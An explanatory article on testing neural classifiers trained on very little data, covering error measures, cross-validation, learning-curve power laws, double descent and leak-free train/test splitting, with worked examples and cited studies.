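# Testing neural classifiers trained on very little data

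## What a small-data test measures

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as emails into spam and not spam. Neural classifiers learn to do this from labelled examples, often tens of thousands or more. A small-data test trains a neural classifier on far fewer examples than usual, then measures how well it sorts examples it wasn't trained on. These tests matter mainly because labels cost money, and some require an expert, such as a doctor for photographs of skin lesions or a birder for photographs of warblers.

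### Ten classes, fifty images each

*Image Classification with Small Datasets* (Brigato, Barz and colleagues, 2022) assembles five small datasets for comparing classifiers. One of them, ciFAIR-10, consists of colour photographs of ten kinds of everyday object, each photograph 32 pixels on a side. The classifier trains on 50 labelled images of each kind, 500 in all, and is tested on another 10,000. The full collection has 50,000 training images (*HydraMix*, 2025), so the classifier gets 1% of them.

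The classifier is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic that turns pixel values into ten scores, one per class. It predicts the class with the highest score. Much of the arithmetic is multiplying inputs by stored numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the scores on the labelled images mostly agree with the labels. Hyperparameters are settings that training does not change, such as the size of each step (the learning rate) or the number of passes through the data. A person or a search program picks them before a run starts, and may pick others for the next run.

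Brigato and colleagues used about 60% of the 500 labeled images as a training set, to fit the weights, and the other 40% as a validation set, to choose the hyperparameters. They trained the network under many settings and kept the setting that did best on the validation images. Then they trained a final network on all 500 images. The label budget is these 500 labels. It doesn't include the 10,000 test images, which were used only to score the final network.

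The usual score is accuracy, the share of test images the network classifies correctly. Error is one minus accuracy. Guessing among ten equally common classes gets 10%. An ordinary network with well-chosen hyperparameters averaged 55.2% in Brigato and colleagues' experiments.

Accuracy is misleading when one class is rare. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives the example of a city where it snows on 25 days in a century. A model that predicts "no snow" every day is right 99.93% of the time but is useless. For two-class problems like this, AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is often a better measure. It equals the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. Suppose a model ranks six positives (P) and six negatives (N), from lowest score to highest, as N N N N P N P P N P P P. There are 36 ways to pair a positive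 with a negative. The lowest positive outranks four negatives, the next two outrank five each, and the top three outrank all six. That makes 4 + 10 + 18 = 32 correctly ordered pairs and an AUROC of 32/36, or about 0.89. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1. The "no snow" model gives every day the same score, so every pair is a tie. Ties count as half, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as random guessing.

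When there are only 500 labeled images, setting some aside for validation takes away labels the classifier needs for training. Cross-validation reduces this loss. It splits the images into, for example, five folds of 100, trains on four folds and scores on the fifth, repeats this until each fold has been used once for scoring, and averages the five scores. *Cross-validation*, from the user guide to the Python library scikit-learn, describes this efficient use of data as a major advantage when samples are very few, but still advises keeping a separate test set for the final score.

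A pre-trained network has already learned from another, usually much larger, dataset before it gets the 500 images. The 55.2% network had no pre-training and started from random weights.

### How little counts as little

No official threshold defines how little data counts as small. Brigato and colleagues describe tens or hundreds of examples per class as extreme. Bruintjes, Lengyel and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Efficient Challenges in Visual Inductive Priors*, review four years of competitions, including one in which entrants trained on 50 images from each of the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard photograph collection. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026), which proposes a new training objective, defines its small-data regime as 2,000 or 5,000 images.

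These definitions conflict. Fifty images in each of 1,000 classes makes 50,000 images, as many as the usual training set in the running example. And 5,000 images spread over ten classes is 500 per class, which is more than "tens", though it is a tenth of the usual training set. A workable rule is to count training data as small if it has tens of examples per class or fewer, or if it is at least ten times smaller than the usual training set for the task. Having only tens of examples per class makes the problem hard in itself. A tenfold cut takes a learning procedure far from the conditions it was designed and tuned for, which can hurt performance even when there are still many examples.

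Few-shot learning is usually a different problem from training on a small dataset alone. A few-shot system may get only one or five examples of each new class, but it has already trained on a large labelled base set, typically in the form of many related tasks, and learned general ways of comparing images. A good few-shot score therefore partly reflects the base set. Brigato and colleagues' small-data classifier gets somewhat more examples per class and no other training data. They exclude pre-trained networks from their benchmark because pre-training would also make the score depend on other data. This rule makes sense for a benchmark but not for most practical work, where someone with 500 labels should use a good pre-trained network if one is available. Bruintjes and colleagues, whose competitions had the same ban, concede that it may be too strict for real settings. Either kind of test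 is legitimate if the score is reported with a description of what the network had learned from beforehand.

### One trained model, or the procedure that made it

Suppose a network trained once on 500 images gets 55% of the test images right. That figure could measure the trained model, meaning this one set of weights, or the learning procedure that produced them, which would have produced different weights from another 500 images.

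Someone about to install the network in a phone app needs to know the error of that trained model. Someone choosing between two training methods, or wondering whether 500 labels will be enough for the next project, needs the average error of the training procedure. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, make the same distinction between the practitioner who deploys a model and the researcher who compares algorithms.

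The distinction is easier to keep hold of in symbols. Let $D$ be the training draw, a random choice of $n$ labelled examples. Let $\xi$ be the seed, which fixes everything else that is random in a run, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. The learning procedure $F$ takes both and returns a trained model $g = F(D,\xi)$. The error of that model is the probability that it misclassifies a fresh example $x$ with true label $y$:

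$$\mathrm{Err}(g) = \Pr_{(x,y)}\left[\,g(x) \neq y\,\right]$$

The expected error of the procedure at $n$ examples averages this over everything that could have come out differently:

$$\mathrm{Err}_n(F) = \mathbb{E}_{D}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\mathbf{1}\{F(D,\xi)(x) \neq y\}\,\right]$$

The term in brackets is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. The formula averages first over test examples, then over seeds, then over training draws of size $n$. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) gives essentially this definition for any loss, not only for mistakes.

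$F$ is the whole training recipe, including any hyperparameter search, rule for stopping training early, or choice among saved versions of the network, provided that every label these steps use comes from $D$. In Brigato and colleagues' results, the network that averaged 55.2% after a hyperparameter search averaged only 46.5% with a learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) that are standard for big datasets. These count as two different choices of $F$, even though the architecture and training objective were the same.

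Now take one run and call its measured test error $\hat e$. It splits exactly into three parts:

$$\hat e = \mathrm{Err}_n(F) + \underbrace{\left[\mathrm{Err}(g) - \mathrm{Err}_n(F)\right]}_{\text{luck of the draw and seed}} + \underbrace{\left[\hat e - \mathrm{Err}(g)\right]}_{\text{luck of the test sample}}$$

More test images shrink the last part, the error from testing on a limited sample. With 10,000 test images and accuracy around 55%, this error will rarely exceed one percentage point, so a single run measures the trained model's accuracy quite well. More test images don't shrink the middle part, the difference between this network's accuracy and the procedure's average. If the 500 training images happened to include an unusually good spread of cats and trucks, the network really is better than that average, and a bigger test set will only measure the advantage more precisely.

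A single run gives an unbiased estimate of the procedure's error, because the effects of the draw and the seed would average out to zero over endless repetitions. But one run is not enough to tell how far off that estimate is. Finding out requires repeating the whole procedure with new draws and new seeds. Brigato and colleagues drew three different sets of 500 images and trained ten networks on each, and their 55.2% is the mean of those 30 networks. Ten networks per set seems a reasonable number to account for the seed, but three draws are few for judging how much the choice of images matters.

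Five-fold cross-validation on 500 images trains five networks on 400 images each, so it estimates the training procedure's average error with 400 examples. It does not test the final network, which is trained later on all 500. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) points out that training on fewer images typically makes the estimate a little pessimistic, because accuracy generally improves with more data.

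Bates and colleagues proved that for ordinary least-squares regression (fitting a linear formula by minimising squared errors) on data with Gaussian noise of constant size, once the inputs are fixed, the cross-validation score carries no information about whether a particular fit was lucky. The true error of the fitted formula depends only on its coefficients, while the cross-validation score depends only on the residuals, the gaps between the formula and the data. Given the inputs, the coefficients and residuals are statistically independent. The theorem does not cover neural networks, but it is a good reason not to treat a cross-validation score as a measure of one particular model's error.

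### Why training accuracy is weak evidence

The network's accuracy on its 500 training images doesn't measure how well it classifies new ones, so the test needs held-out images. The scikit-learn guide gives the example of a model that merely repeats the labels of examples it has already seen. Such a model would score perfectly on those examples but predict nothing useful about new ones.

Real networks can behave almost exactly like that. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) replaced all the labels in a training set with random ones, so the labels had no relation to the images, and trained standard image networks without changing any hyperparameters. The networks fitted the random labels perfectly, but their error on the ten-class test set was 90%, the same as guessing. On ImageNet, a network reached 95.2% training accuracy on a million random labels across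 1,000 categories.

With little data, even a linear classifier can fit random labels. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input, with 8,192 inputs and 100 examples. A linear probe has one weight per input, so fitting it to 100 labels means solving 100 equations in 8,192 unknowns. Unless some example is a weighted sum of the others, a solution exists for any labels, even labels assigned by coin flip. The paper therefore counts only accuracy on examples the probe was not trained on.

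A network with 100% accuracy on its training images may score 10% on new images or well over 90%, so perfect training accuracy is not in itself a bad sign. The same networks can fit random labels or true ones, and when they fit the true labels they also do well on the test set, a puzzle that *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) takes up. Most of the models that *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) examined on CIFAR-10, the ten-class collection from which ciFAIR-10 derives, fit their training set completely.

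A test set can measure a model's accuracy because its images had no influence on the weights, so each image is a fair trial with a chance of success equal to the model's true accuracy. This stops being true if somebody adjusts hyperparameters until the test score looks good, because information about the test set then leaks into the model. The same leak can happen by accident when the training set contains copies of test images. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, found that 3.3% of the test images in CIFAR-10 and 10% of those in the hundred-class CIFAR-100 had duplicates in the training set. They replaced the duplicates with new images to create ciFAIR, which the running example uses for this reason.

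### What the tests can answer

Small-data tests can address three questions. The first is how fast accuracy falls as the training set shrinks. Answering it means measuring $\mathrm{Err}_n(F)$ at several values of $n$ with everything else held fixed. Comparisons that also change other things are hard to interpret. Bruintjes and colleagues found that the winners of their competitions scored around 15 percentage points below the leaders on the corresponding large benchmarks, but they note that their contests also drew fewer competitors, so the missing data may not explain the whole gap. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) comes closer to varying only $n$. It trains the same two kinds of probe at ten training-set sizes, from 32 labels to a million.

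A small-data test can also show which of two procedures does better when data are scarce. It then measures the difference between their expected errors at the same small $n$, with the same label budget for each. Harmonic Networks, a design that builds its image filters from preset wave patterns, averaged 58.0% accuracy on the 500-image task, against 55.2% for the ordinary network, each over 30 runs. A ranking at 50,000 images would not have settled which was better at 500, because settings that suit plentiful data can fail badly on so few images.

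A clean test set rules out memorization as the explanation for a high score, but it doesn't rule out shortcuts. Suppose every truck in the collection was photographed with the same camera, which adds a slight blue tint. A network could then identify the trucks by their tint in both the training and test images, and classify them all correctly without having learned anything about trucks.

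## What to expect when the training set shrinks tenfold

Before anyone trains a network on the smaller set, a short calculation gives a rough idea of how far its accuracy will fall. It starts from the learning curve, which plots a procedure's expected error against the number of training examples. (Many papers on neural networks use the same name for a plot of error against training time, which is a different curve.) On many tasks a formula with three constants comes close to the measured curve:

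$$\mathrm{error}(n) = a + b\,n^{-c}$$

The constant $a$ is the floor, the error that would remain with unlimited data. Ambiguous images and wrong labels contribute to it, and so do the limits of the network. The other term, $b\,n^{-c}$, is the reducible error, which more examples would remove. The constant $b$ sets its size and $c$ sets how quickly it changes with $n$. A tenfold cut multiplies the reducible error by the same factor at any starting size:

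$$b\,(n/10)^{-c} = 10^{c}\cdot b\,n^{-c}$$

With $c = 0.3$ the factor is about 2, and with $c = 0.7$ it is about 5.

Suppose a ten-class network trained on 50,000 images has an error of 8%, made up of a 5% floor and 3 points of reducible error. The formula then predicts:

| Training images | Error if c = 0.3 | Error if c = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 8% | 8% |
| 5,000 | 11% | 20% |
| 500 | 17% | 80% |
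| 50 | 29% | 383% |

An error rate can't exceed 100%, so the formula must fail before it reaches 383%. But the rest of the table shows that the error depends heavily on $c$. Two networks with the same score at 50,000 images could be nine points apart at 5,000, and at 500 one could be useless and the other quite good.

The increase in error also depends on the floor. If the floor were 7% rather than 5%, only one percentage point of the error would be reducible, and a tenfold cut in the training set at $c = 0.3$ would raise the error to 9% instead of 11%.

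### Where the exponents come from

Theorists have studied learning curves since at least 1965, according to the review *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021). Much of the theory predicted that error would follow a power law in training set size, with an exponent of 0.5 or 1. Hestness, Narang and colleagues published the best-known measurements on modern networks in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). At Baidu, they trained networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on subsets that roughly doubled in size at each step, and searched for the best network at each size. Error followed a power law in all four areas, but the exponents were mostly between 0.07 and 0.35, much smaller than predicted.

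The exponent depends on the whole learning procedure and on how errors are scored, so even one experiment may not have a single exponent. For ImageNet photographs, Hestness and colleagues measured 0.309 when only the network's first guess counted and 0.488 when any of its top five guesses could be right. Cutting the data tenfold would about double the first error and triple the second. For translation, they measured 0.36 and 0.30 with networks of fixed size, but about 0.13 when they chose the best size for each amount of data.

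It also depends on whether the formula has a floor. The fixed-size translation curves had one, but most of the curves from Baidu didn't. Hoiem, Gupta and Li (2020), in *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks*, included a floor for image classifiers, and Viering and Loog give the resulting exponents as 0.3 and 0.7. Leaving out the floor makes the exponent look smaller. On a plot with logarithmic axes, the downward slope of the full formula is

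$$c\cdot\frac{b\,n^{-c}}{a + b\,n^{-c}}$$

or $c$ times the reducible share of the error. In the example above with $c = 0.7$, three eighths of the error at 50,000 images is reducible, so the slope there is only 0.26. Someone who took 0.26 as the exponent and ignored the floor would predict 15% error at 5,000 images, where the full formula gives 20%. A published exponent is only safe to use with the formula it came from.

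Viering and Loog are fairly sceptical of the evidence for a power law, partly because, they say, Hestness and colleagues tried no competing formulas and didn't measure how well the power law fitted. One older study in their review compared several formulas for decision trees on 121 datasets. At least one formula fitted well on 86 of them. An exponential curve was best on 64, and the power law with a floor was best on 13. Viering and Loog conclude that the power law is no more than a good candidate.

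More recent work supports part of the Baidu result. In *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026) used eight prediction tasks on tabular data, such as flight delays and bank fraud, with training sets from 10,000 rows to about ten million. At every size, they retuned the methods they trained from scratch. Within a task, these methods mostly improved at similar rates, and separate exponents fitted the results only slightly better than a shared one. Pre-trained networks that take the training rows as input, without changing their weights, improved at quite different rates, so an exponent from a network trained from scratch may be a poor guide to a pre-trained one.

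A toy model shows one way a power law can arise. In *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021), a learner memorises the label of every item it meets and fails on every new item. If item $i$ turns up with probability $\theta_i$, the expected error after $n$ examples is

$$\sum_i \theta_i\,(1-\theta_i)^n$$

Each term is the chance that the next item is $i$ multiplied by the chance that $i$ hasn't appeared yet. With $m$ equally common items, the sum is about $e^{-n/m}$, which isn't a power law. Cutting the training set from $5m$ examples to $0.5m$ would then raise the error from under 1% to 61%. If instead a few items are common and a great many are rare, as with words in a text, and the $i$-th most common has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the error falls as $n^{-c}$ with $c = \alpha/(1+\alpha)$. A tenfold cut then multiplies the error by $10^c$, and $c$ is smaller when more of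 the task lies in rare cases.

Memorisation is at most part of the explanation, because real networks also generalise. *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Novikov, 2026) shows that quite different mechanisms can produce curves of the same shape, so a good fit to a power law is no evidence about how a network learns.

### Why the formula fails near chance

As $n$ shrinks towards zero, $b\,n^{-c}$ grows without limit, but real error levels off near the error of random guessing, which is 90% for ten equally common classes. For this reason, *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) requires a suitable curve formula to start at the error of random guessing when there is no data and to end at a floor. On logarithmic axes, the curve is flat near chance, then slopes down, then flattens again near the floor. The power law describes the slope and the lower flat part.

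The length of the learning curve's upper flat part varies greatly. In the Baidu experiments, networks did roughly as well as guessing when trained on fewer than about 25 images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, or about 25,000 images in total. *Investigating classification learning curves for automatically generated and labelled plant images* (2022) reports that the power law starts at 900 images for a standard image network trained on plant photographs. Handwritten digits are much easier. In informal working notes, Michael Nielsen reports 57% accuracy from ten training images, one per digit, and 87% from a hundred, compared with 99% from the full 50,000. Nielsen warns that these were quick experiments, but 57% is well above the 10% expected from guessing.

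A score near chance doesn't always mean there is too little data. Hestness and colleagues found that networks with badly chosen settings or starting weights sometimes did no better than guessing on training sets large enough for the power law to hold. So if a network scores 10% on ten classes after training on 500 images, it makes sense to try other settings before concluding that 500 images are too few.

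The 80% error at 500 images in the table above is also doubtful, because it is close enough to 90% that the real curve may already be bending. We can conclude only that the network would probably do badly.

### From 10 to 1,280 images per class

Brigato and Iocchi (2020), in *A Close Look at Deep Learning with Small Data*, measured this part of the curve closely. They trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 with 10 to 1,280 images in each of the ten classes, and averaged ten runs at every size. One was a plain convolutional network, which slides small filters over the image, with four such layers. Another was ResNet-20, a deeper network with shortcuts between layers. They ran both with and without augmentation, which means training on randomly shifted and mirrored versions of the images. The accuracies were:

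| Images per class | Plain network | ResNet-20 | Plain, augmented | ResNet-20, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31.9% | 23.3% | 32.5% | 26.6% |
| 20 | 37.0% | 29.0% | 38.2% | 33.9% |
| 40 | 42.5% | 31.9% | 45.5% | 38.5% |
| 80 | 48.1% | 38.5% | 52.6% | 46.9% |
| 160 | 53.9% | 44.7% | 60.3% | 60.3% |
| 320 | 59.5% | 51.3% | 67.7% | 71.0% |
| 640 | 64.8% | 62.3% | 73.0% | 79.4% |
| 1,280 | 69.8% | 71.5% | 77.2% | 84.8% |

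In the first column, every doubling of the data adds between five and six points of accuracy. A tenfold cut is a bit more than three halvings, so it lowers accuracy by about 18 points anywhere in this range.

The formula doesn't predict that regularity. The first doubling removes 7% of the remaining error and the last removes 14%, so the curve gets steeper on logarithmic axes as data is added, whereas a power law with a floor would get flatter. This is probably because all these training sets, from 100 images to 12,800, are still in the transition between guessing and the power law. That is awkward for a small-data test, because this is the range where one would want a prediction.

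In the other columns, error rises at different rates as the same image set shrinks. A tenfold cut from 1,280 images per class almost triples the error for the augmented ResNet-20 but raises it by about 60% for the plain network without augmentation.

A network that scores well with plentiful data can still score poorly when data is scarce. With 1,280 images per class, the plain network without augmentation reached 89.9% on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothes, and 88.6% on SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers. With ten images per class, it still scored 73.3% on Fashion-MNIST but only 28.8% on SVHN.

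All these accuracies are probably somewhat too high, because Brigato and Iocchi took the best test accuracy that each run reached at any point in training, which amounts to using the test set to decide when to stop. They also kept most settings the same at every training set size, and careful tuning can shift the curve a good deal. The tuned network in the running example averaged 55.2% with 50 images per class, more than either network here reached with 80.

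### Why error can peak

Training on less data sometimes lowers the error. Some curves of error against training set size have a peak, a range of sizes where adding examples raises the error before it falls again. This is called sample-wise double descent, because the error falls, rises and then falls a second time.

*More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (Nakkiran, 2019) works through the clearest case, which is fitting a linear formula. Each example has $d = 1{,}000$ input numbers and a target equal to a weighted sum of the inputs plus a little random noise. The learner must find the 1,000 weights.

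With far fewer than 1,000 examples, there are more weights than examples, so many sets of weights fit the data exactly. Gradient descent, the usual training method, reaches the set with the smallest weights if it starts from zero. These weights miss much of the true pattern, but they don't take extreme values. With exactly 1,000 examples, only one set of weights fits, and it reproduces the noise in every target as well as the pattern. With many more than 1,000 examples, no set of weights can fit them all exactly, and the best fit averages out the noise.

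With 1,000 training examples, the learner does poorly on new inputs because the data barely covers some directions in the space of inputs. The first 999 examples leave just one direction open. The next example will mostly repeat directions that the others cover and extend only slightly into the open one. Suppose it extends by 0.01 and its target is off by 0.1. To fit that target exactly, the learner has to change its weight in that direction by 0.1/0.01 = 10, while the whole vector of true weights has a length of only 1. The resulting formula fits the training data perfectly but predicts very poorly on new inputs.

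For a large $d$, Nakkiran gives approximate formulas for the average squared error beyond the unavoidable noise, where $\sigma$ is the typical size of the noise and the true weights have length 1:

$$\left(1-\frac{n}{d}\right) + \sigma^2\,\frac{n}{d-n}\quad (n<d), \qquad\qquad \sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n-d}\quad (n>d)$$

The first term is the error from the part of the pattern that the learner hasn't seen yet, and it shrinks steadily as examples are added. The terms with $\sigma^2$ are the error from noise, which grows sharply near $n = d$. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the total error falls from 0.51 at 500 examples to 0.19 at 900, then rises to 1.0 at 990, so someone with 990 examples would do better to train on only 900 of them. The error falls again to 0.1 at 1,100 examples and 0.01 at 2,000.

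A neural network's test error tends to peak when the network can only just fit its training set. The number of examples at which this happens depends on the architecture, the length of training and the data, and need not equal the number of weights. *Analog Physical Systems Can Exhibit Double Descent* (2025) describes a small physical learning network with 32 adjustable parameters whose test error peaked at five training points. Wrong labels make the peak higher, as *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) notes in a summary of earlier work. This is consistent with the linear case, where fitting noise raises the test error.

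The peak still has no full general explanation, but some simple remedies can reduce it. *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026) examines the matching peak that appears as network size varies, in image networks trained with noisy labels. Averaging the predicted probabilities from eight sampled sets of weights reduced that peak. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, argue that double descent is mostly a curiosity. They don't expect it with suitable regularisation (such as a penalty on large weights) or early stopping, and they note that it generally doesn't appear in large studies of how language and vision models scale.

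A tuned network will therefore probably show no peak in test error. A peak is more likely with a linear classifier that has no penalty on its weights. If that classifier takes 8,192 activations of a language model as input, a training set of about 8,000 examples is a bad choice for evaluating it.

### How common irregular curves are

The best count comes from *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025), a database of learning curves for 28 types of classifier, each trained on 265 tabular classification datasets. The training sets start at 16 examples and grow by about 9% at a time. *LCDB 1.1* repeats every curve over 25 splits of the data, and within a split, each training set contains all the smaller ones.

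With so many training set sizes, some rises in error will be due to luck. Yan and colleagues therefore found the largest rise between any smaller and any larger training set on a curve, then used a paired t-test to check whether it held up across the 25 repeats. They divided the test's 0.05 threshold by the number of pairs they could have picked. A curve with 50 sizes has 1,225 pairs, so a rise would count only if the probability of getting it by chance were below 0.05/1,225, or about 1 in 25,000. They used a similar test for curves that bulge upwards instead of flattening out steadily.

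About 14% of the curves failed at least one of the tests. Yan and colleagues estimate that chance alone could account for at most 5%. The failure rate was 1.5% for decision trees and 58.1% for one kind of support vector machine (a classifier that looks for the widest gap between classes). For multilayer perceptrons, plain neural networks in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer, it was 27.9%.

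The figure for neural networks includes curves that never rise but bend the wrong way, as a curve does when it stays near chance and then falls. Error rose significantly on 21.1% of the perceptron curves.

Much of this came from feeding the network raw inputs, where one column of a table might hold ages and the next incomes in dollars. When Yan and colleagues standardised the columns, giving each a mean of 0 and the same spread, the rate fell from 27.9% to 16.6%. On 72 more carefully chosen datasets, it fell from 29.2% to 6.9%. Rescaling every column to run from 0 to 1 instead helped much less.

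Many of the peaks came from a final batch that was too small. Networks usually train on small batches of examples, and the last batch gets whatever is left over. If the batch size is 200 and the training set has 401 examples, the last batch is a single example, and a step based on one example can throw the weights off. Yan and colleagues spotted the problem because the peaks lined up at particular training set sizes across unrelated datasets. Standardising removed the peaks altogether in the 72 datasets.

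Some perceptron curves also had sudden drops, where error hardly changed over a range of training-set sizes and then fell sharply. Yan and colleagues identified these drops by eye, and scaling the inputs consistently removed them. A sudden drop in a small-data test could be a real threshold, such as a critical dataset size below which a network only memorises, but the scaling is worth checking first.

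Dips, where error rises and doesn't recover by the end of the curve, are harder to dismiss. Before scaling, 7.1% of the curves on the 72 datasets had one. Perceptrons were among the classifiers least prone to dips, with dips on only 2.8% of their curves. A different sort of dip can happen when the test data differ from the training data. In the work by Rubachev and colleagues, the test rows usually came from a later period. When they tuned networks on rows from the training period, increasing the training set beyond a certain size made the networks better on rows from that period but worse on the later ones in several tasks. When they tuned on rows more like the test set, performance on the later rows generally held steady or improved as the training set grew.

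LCDB 1.1 ran all its classifiers on the default settings of a standard software library, without tuning. Yan and colleagues say that whether the irregular shapes persist after tuning is still to be tested. The 27.9% figure is therefore a fair warning about untuned networks on tabular data, not an estimate for a tuned image classifier.

### When the better procedure changes with size

Brigato and Iocchi's table also shows that a test at 1,280 images per class would have led someone with only 10 to choose the wrong network. Without augmentation, the plain network beats ResNet-20 by about nine points at 10 images per class and loses to it by about two points at 1,280. With augmentation, the two tie at 160 images per class, and ResNet-20 leads at larger sizes.

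Such crossings are common among older methods. Viering and Loog cite a comparison of logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, with decision trees on 36 datasets. The curves crossed on 15 of them, with logistic regression ahead on small samples and the trees ahead on large ones. The usual explanation is that a flexible method can eventually represent more of the true pattern but needs more data to learn it. Flexibility depends on more than the number of weights. ResNet-20 has fewer weights than the plain network, about 273,000 against 398,000, but it is deeper and does twice as much arithmetic per image. Brigato and Iocchi also trained the two networks with different optimisers, so the difference in architecture may not be the only cause of the crossing.

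Hestness and colleagues, by contrast, found in their experiments that a better architecture lowered $b$ but did not change $c$. Two curves with the same $c$ and no floor keep the same ratio at every size and never cross, so one could save compute by comparing architectures on small data and expect the better one to stay better with more data. Hestness and colleagues warn that the small set must be large enough for the power law to hold, and that it's hard to tell whether it is. The crossing in Brigato and Iocchi's table occurs where the curves bend near chance performance and the power law doesn't hold. If two procedures differ in their floor or exponent, their curves can also cross at any size. A good ranking at 50,000 images is therefore a reason to include a procedure in a comparison at 500, but not to skip the comparison.

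### Choosing the sizes and extrapolating

Training sizes should be evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, as Viering and Loog suggest, because going from 500 to 1,000 examples tends to matter far more than going from 49,500 to 50,000. For a full set of 50,000, reasonable sizes are 50,000, 16,000, 5,000, 1,600 and 500, and the classifier needs to be tuned separately at each one.

Widely spaced training set sizes can miss a peak in error. In Nakkiran's example, the error is 0.42 with 600 examples and 0.05 with 1,200, but far higher with 1,000. If a linear classifier is involved, it's worth adding a size close to its number of inputs. For a network that trains in batches, it's worth checking that no size leaves a last batch of one or two examples.

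Fewer than five sizes leave the curve's three constants too uncertain. Suppose the error is 8% at 50,000 images and 11% at 5,000. Both points fit a curve with a floor of 5% and $c = 0.3$, one with a floor of 7% and $c = 0.6$, and one with no floor and $c = 0.14$. At 500 images, these curves give errors of 17%, 23% and 15%. Hoiem and colleagues found that even with more points, small changes in the measured errors could shift the individual constants a lot while the curve still fitted well. They recommend instead reporting the error at one chosen size and how strongly the error there depends on the amount of data, since both numbers are more stable.

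Software will usually return a fit, even a bad one. *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data* (2026), which fitted the formula to seven training sizes at a time, kept the exponent between 0 and 3 and flagged any fit whose exponent reached 3. That precaution takes little effort. A better one, which Viering and Loog recommend, is to leave some of the measured sizes out of the fit and check how well it predicts the results at those sizes.

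Extrapolating to a smaller training set is rarely necessary, because someone with 50,000 labels can quickly train on 500 of them. The prediction is still useful as a check on the test. Hestness and colleagues treated departures from the power law as a sign that something was wrong with the settings, and in their language models, increasing the batch size and learning rate usually closed much of the gap.

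Downward extrapolation can be badly off, though, when it replaces running the test. In Brigato and Iocchi's table, the plain network without augmentation had an error of 68% at 10 images per class. A straight line on logarithmic axes through its errors at 640 and 1,280 per class predicts 88%. Extrapolating upward is also inaccurate, since a line through the errors at the two smallest sizes predicts 40% at 1,280 per class, where the measured error was 30%. Two points give only a crude fit, but a straight line fitted to more points would still miss the curve in the data.

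Upward extrapolation matters most in practice, because somebody has to decide whether to pay for extra labels before they exist. The evidence on its accuracy is mixed. *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?* (2025) fitted power laws to chest X-ray classifiers built on pre-trained models. The slope of the curve at 50 labelled examples correlated strongly with the AUROC at which the classifier eventually levelled off. This is encouraging, but a correlation across tasks doesn't show how large the forecast error will be for any one task. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026), an overview of sample-size methods, describes the accuracy of such extrapolation as variable and reports that adding similar data from elsewhere improved it.

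It is sensible to decide in advance how close a forecast has to be. *Data-Efficient Deep Learning* (2026), on classifying readings from motion sensors, set its tolerances before collecting data and then checked how early a small pilot gave a reliable curve. A curve fitted to 500 labels is a reasonable basis for deciding whether to buy another 500, which will then test the forecast, but a poor one for promising a particular accuracy at 50,000. Even a good forecast holds only if the new examples come from the same source as the old ones.

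## Building the training subsets and the test set

It is hard to cut a training set from 50,000 images to 500 without changing anything else. A careless cut can change the mix of classes, the hospitals that supplied the scans, or the number of test images with a copy in the training set, and any of these changes can move the score by several points.

A safe order of work is:

1. Decide what counts as one independent item (an image, a patient, a galaxy) and search the whole collection for near-duplicates.
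2. Set aside a large test set of whole items and leave it alone.
3. Delete anything in the remaining pool that copies a test item.
4. Choose training set sizes evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale.
5. Shuffle the pool and take the first 500 items, the first 1,600 and so on, with the same class shares each time. Repeat with new shuffles.
6. Fit any preprocessing on each subset separately, then tune, train and score.

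### Splitting by patient instead of by image

The test set is chosen first so that every training size is scored on the same examples. Otherwise, a gap between two scores might only mean that one test set was easier. Yan and colleagues, whose database covers many small datasets, redrew the test set five times, taking 10% of the rows up to a maximum of 5,000. Redrawing makes sense when a single test set would be so small that luck could decide the result, but it is unnecessary with 50,000 labels.

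Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, advise splitting the data by whatever will be new when the classifier is in use. If it has to work on new people, 600 short brain-wave recordings from 30 people are only 30 independent items. Splitting by recording puts the same people in both the training and test sets. Repeating such a split many times makes the score more stable, but it still measures performance on people who were in the training set.

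Neighbouring slices of one brain scan look almost the same. Yağış and colleagues found that dividing slices at random between training and test sets inflated accuracy at detecting Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease by 29% to 55% across four datasets, according to a summary in *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (2026). Photographs of a patient's two eyes raise the same problem, as do pairs of texts that differ in a single respect, so both members of each pair should go in the same set.

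Public benchmarks often have images from the same patient in both the training and test sets. One popular brain-tumour collection has 3,064 slices from only 233 patients. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) examined a widely used dataset that includes some of these slices. Of the dataset's 1,600 test images, 201 could be traced to the original collection, and 95.5% of those had another slice from the same patient in the training set.

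The effect of a tenfold cut also depends on whether slices or patients are sampled. A random tenth of the 3,064 slices would include about 175 of the 233 patients, because a patient with 13 slices has only about a one-in-four chance of having none selected ($0.9^{13} \approx 0.25$). A random tenth of the patients would be 23 people. Someone deciding whether to recruit more patients should reduce the number of patients, since reducing the number of slices mostly measures the value of extra slices from the same people.

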